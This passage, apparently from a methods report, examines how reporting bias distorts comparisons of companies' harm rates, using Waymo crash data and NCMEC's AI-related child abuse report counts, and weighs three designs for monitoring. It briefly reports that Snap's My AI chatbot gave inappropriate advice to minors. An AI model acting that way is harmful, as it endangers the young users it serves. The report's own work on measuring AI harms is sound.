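A₁ and A₂ are company A's recorded harm rates in the first and second periods, and B₁ and B₂ are company B's. Suppose A's rate falls from 10 to 6 per million uses while B's falls from 4 to 3.2. A has the higher recorded rate in both periods, perhaps only because it is more famous. But A's rate falls by 40 per cent and B's by 20 per cent, so the relative change, (A₂/A₁)/(B₂/B₁), is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

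As with comparisons between years, a stable reporting bias cancels out. The comparison between companies is correct as long as the probability that an incident is recorded changes by the same factor for both. That condition fails if one company starts looking much harder for problems or journalists start taking an interest in it. The method also shows only which company improved faster, not which is safer.

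### Does Waymo crash more than its rivals?

Company comparisons should be easiest for automated vehicles, because American law requires operators to report certain crashes. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *Half of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Crashes Are Waymos* (2026) reported that Waymo vehicles were involved in just over half of 2,150 incidents and called the figure concerning, without adjusting for miles driven. The headline also mislabels Waymo's robotaxis, which don't need an attentive human driver, as driver assistance systems.

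Mengesha and colleagues give Waymo's share of both crash reports and miles, which allows a simple adjustment:

| | Waymo | All other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of crash reports | 68% | 32% |
| Share of miles | 49% | 51% |
| Crash share ÷ mileage share | 1.39 | 0.63 |

Dividing 1.39 by 0.63 suggests that Waymo has 2.2 times as many crash reports per mile as the other companies combined. Mengesha and colleagues don't make this claim, and used the two shares only to estimate the industry's total mileage. There are also several reasons to distrust the ratio.

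The mileage share covers all the miles the industry had driven by May 2025, but the crash share has no stated period and may cover a different one. Waymo was expanding quickly, so its share of recent miles may have been higher. If it drove 60 per cent of the miles in the period the crash reports cover, the ratio falls to 1.4.

The Waymo mileage milestones that Mengesha and colleagues cite are for fully autonomous driving, but the crash reports include cars with a human safety driver. In the IIHS figures, 25 of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes happened with a safety driver supervising. If the 49 per cent leaves out supervised miles, removing the same proportion of Waymo's crash reports lowers the ratio to about 1.6. Safety drivers can also prevent crashes, so a company that uses them more often might have a lower crash rate despite worse software.

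Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent below in San Francisco, so a company's overall result can depend on where it operates. Self-driving trucks may also spend far more of their time on motorways, where there are no pedestrians crossing.

If the other companies reported their crashes at only half Waymo's rate, the true ratio would be 1.1. There is no direct evidence that they did, but reporting can vary more for small scrapes than for serious crashes. Waymo had 56 per cent of the police-reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024, and using that share instead of 68 per cent gives a ratio of 1.3. The different years could explain some of this drop, since Cruise was still operating for most of them.

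One likely error works in the opposite direction, making Waymo look better by comparison. The crash reports cover every operator, but the mileage total covers only members of the industry association. The other companies' total therefore leaves out any miles that non-members drove, which makes their crash rate look too high.

These adjustments overlap, so multiplying them wouldn't give a corrected ratio. The available figures can't show whether Waymo crashes more or less often than its rivals. IIHS points out that companies don't have to report their miles or whether a human was supervising, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Researchers therefore can't calculate meaningful rates for the other companies, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Publishing this data exposes Waymo to criticism that its rivals can avoid by withholding theirs.

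#### The comparison with human drivers

The evidence comparing Waymo with human drivers is much better. Waymo (2026) analysed more than 170 million driverless miles and reported 92 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same conditions, 83 per cent fewer with an airbag deployment and 82 per cent fewer with any injury. The company has an interest in these results, but IIHS found almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 81 per cent, over about 50 million driverless miles.

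Both comparisons rely on adjustments. EVwire, a trade newsletter, notes that Waymo compares itself with human drivers on surface streets rather than freeways, and that it has to estimate how many injury crashes go unreported. Even a fairly big error in that estimate would not eliminate an 82 per cent reduction.

This result cannot be combined with the ratio of 2.2, because the 82 per cent refers to injuries, while most of the crash reports behind the 2.2 involve only property damage. Combining them would put Waymo at 18 per cent of the human rate and its rivals, with less than half of Waymo's rate, at about 8 per cent. The companies that publish the least would then appear to be the safest drivers.

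### When a company reports more because it looks harder

When American online services become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material, they must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The reporting form has a box marked "Generative AI". According to NCMEC, AI-related reports rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports with that box ticked in the first half of 2025, and OpenAI came second with 75,000. Ranking companies by these counts makes Amazon's AI look five times as dangerous as OpenAI's. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, many readers concluded that AI systems were producing large numbers of new abuse images.

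Amazon had been scanning the data it used to train its AI models for copies of known images of real victims. It said none of its reports involved AI-generated material. It had also set its matching software to flag doubtful cases, which produced a high percentage of false positives. The reports didn't include the files, so NCMEC couldn't check them. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes Amazon as saying it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that its reports would lack the information needed to act on them.

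NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* confirms that Amazon AI Services filed more than 1.1 million of the year's 1.5 million AI-related reports. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) had earlier put the increase in such reports at fifteen-fold or more, and the final figures make it about 22-fold.

Excluding Amazon's, there were about 400,000 reports in 2025, six times the total for 2024. The 2024 total may include some of the 30,759 reports that Amazon AI Services filed that year. If it includes all of them, reports from everyone else rose elevenfold. NCMEC says more than 182,000 of the non-Amazon reports in 2025 involved offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI-made abuse material. The original headlines were badly wrong about Amazon, but reports from everyone else still rose sharply. Other companies may also have started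 looking harder, so that increase doesn't reliably measure the change in abuse.

A company that never scans its data may file no reports of this kind and so appear to have no problem. More than 2,000 companies had registered to report to NCMEC, but only just over 300 did so in 2025. Some of the others probably had nothing to report and some probably didn't look, but readers can't tell which from the totals.

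To compare companies fairly, a record-keeper needs to know how many files each one scanned and how many matches a person confirmed. Suppose one company scans 100 million files, flags 1,000 and confirms 100. Another scans 1 million, flags 10 and confirms 5. The first has flagged 100 times as many files, but the second has five times as many confirmed cases per million files scanned.

### Three ways to run a comparison

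| Design | What it costs | What it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed panel of companies | Perhaps 400 to 800 hours for 20 companies, five harms and five years | Whether recorded harm fell faster at one company than at others | Public sources may cover the companies differently |
| Full case history of each system | Weeks or months per system | Why a system failed and whether a fix worked | Too few systems to rank companies |
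| Common reporting by all companies | A law or binding agreement, staff at every company, and people to check the reports | How companies' harm rates compare, if they also report use and search effort | Companies can't report harms they never detect |

Mengesha and colleagues estimate that answering one of their monitoring questions takes one to two hours. Tracking five harms at twenty companies requires 100 questions for each pair of consecutive years, so a five-year panel, which has four such pairs, would take 400 to 800 hours. This is probably an underestimate, because finding out how much people use a product can easily take more than two hours. New companies can join in a separate group each year so that they don't change the original panel's trend.

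A case history follows a system from release to retirement, including its updates, complaints and failures. For Snap's chatbot, My AI, it would include details that a yearly count can miss. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, a 2023 test found that the chatbot gave inappropriate advice to minors, and Snap added safeguards that April. In August, My AI posted a strange image to its own Snapchat story, which Snap blamed on a glitch. In October, the British data protection regulator issued a preliminary enforcement notice about how Snap had assessed the chatbot's privacy risks.

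A count might reduce all this to a single incident, probably the strange image. If Snap shared its test results and complaints, a full history could show whether the safeguards reduced bad advice to minors, which matters far more. Researchers should choose which systems to follow before anything goes wrong, for example by tracking every companion chatbot that launches in a given year. If they choose only systems with famous failures, they can't learn what the safer ones did differently.

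Common reporting could answer the most questions, but a legal duty to report isn't enough. The vehicle rules require every operator to report crashes but not mileage. IIHS's researchers also had to remove hundreds of redundant records and about a quarter of the reported crashes. The child protection rules require companies to report what they find but don't require them to search equally hard. A useful common system would require each company to report its harms, how much its products were used and how it looked for problems, and would let an outside auditor check a sample.

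Common reporting also needs someone to check the quality of the reports over time. NCMEC named 12 companies, including Amazon AI Services and Elon Musk's xAI, that gave too little information to identify the jurisdiction in more than half of their 2025 reports. NCMEC saw significant improvements from Amazon AI Services, xAI and the dating app Grindr in early 2026. If these companies now check their matches more carefully before reporting them, their totals could fall without any drop in the amount of abuse material they find.
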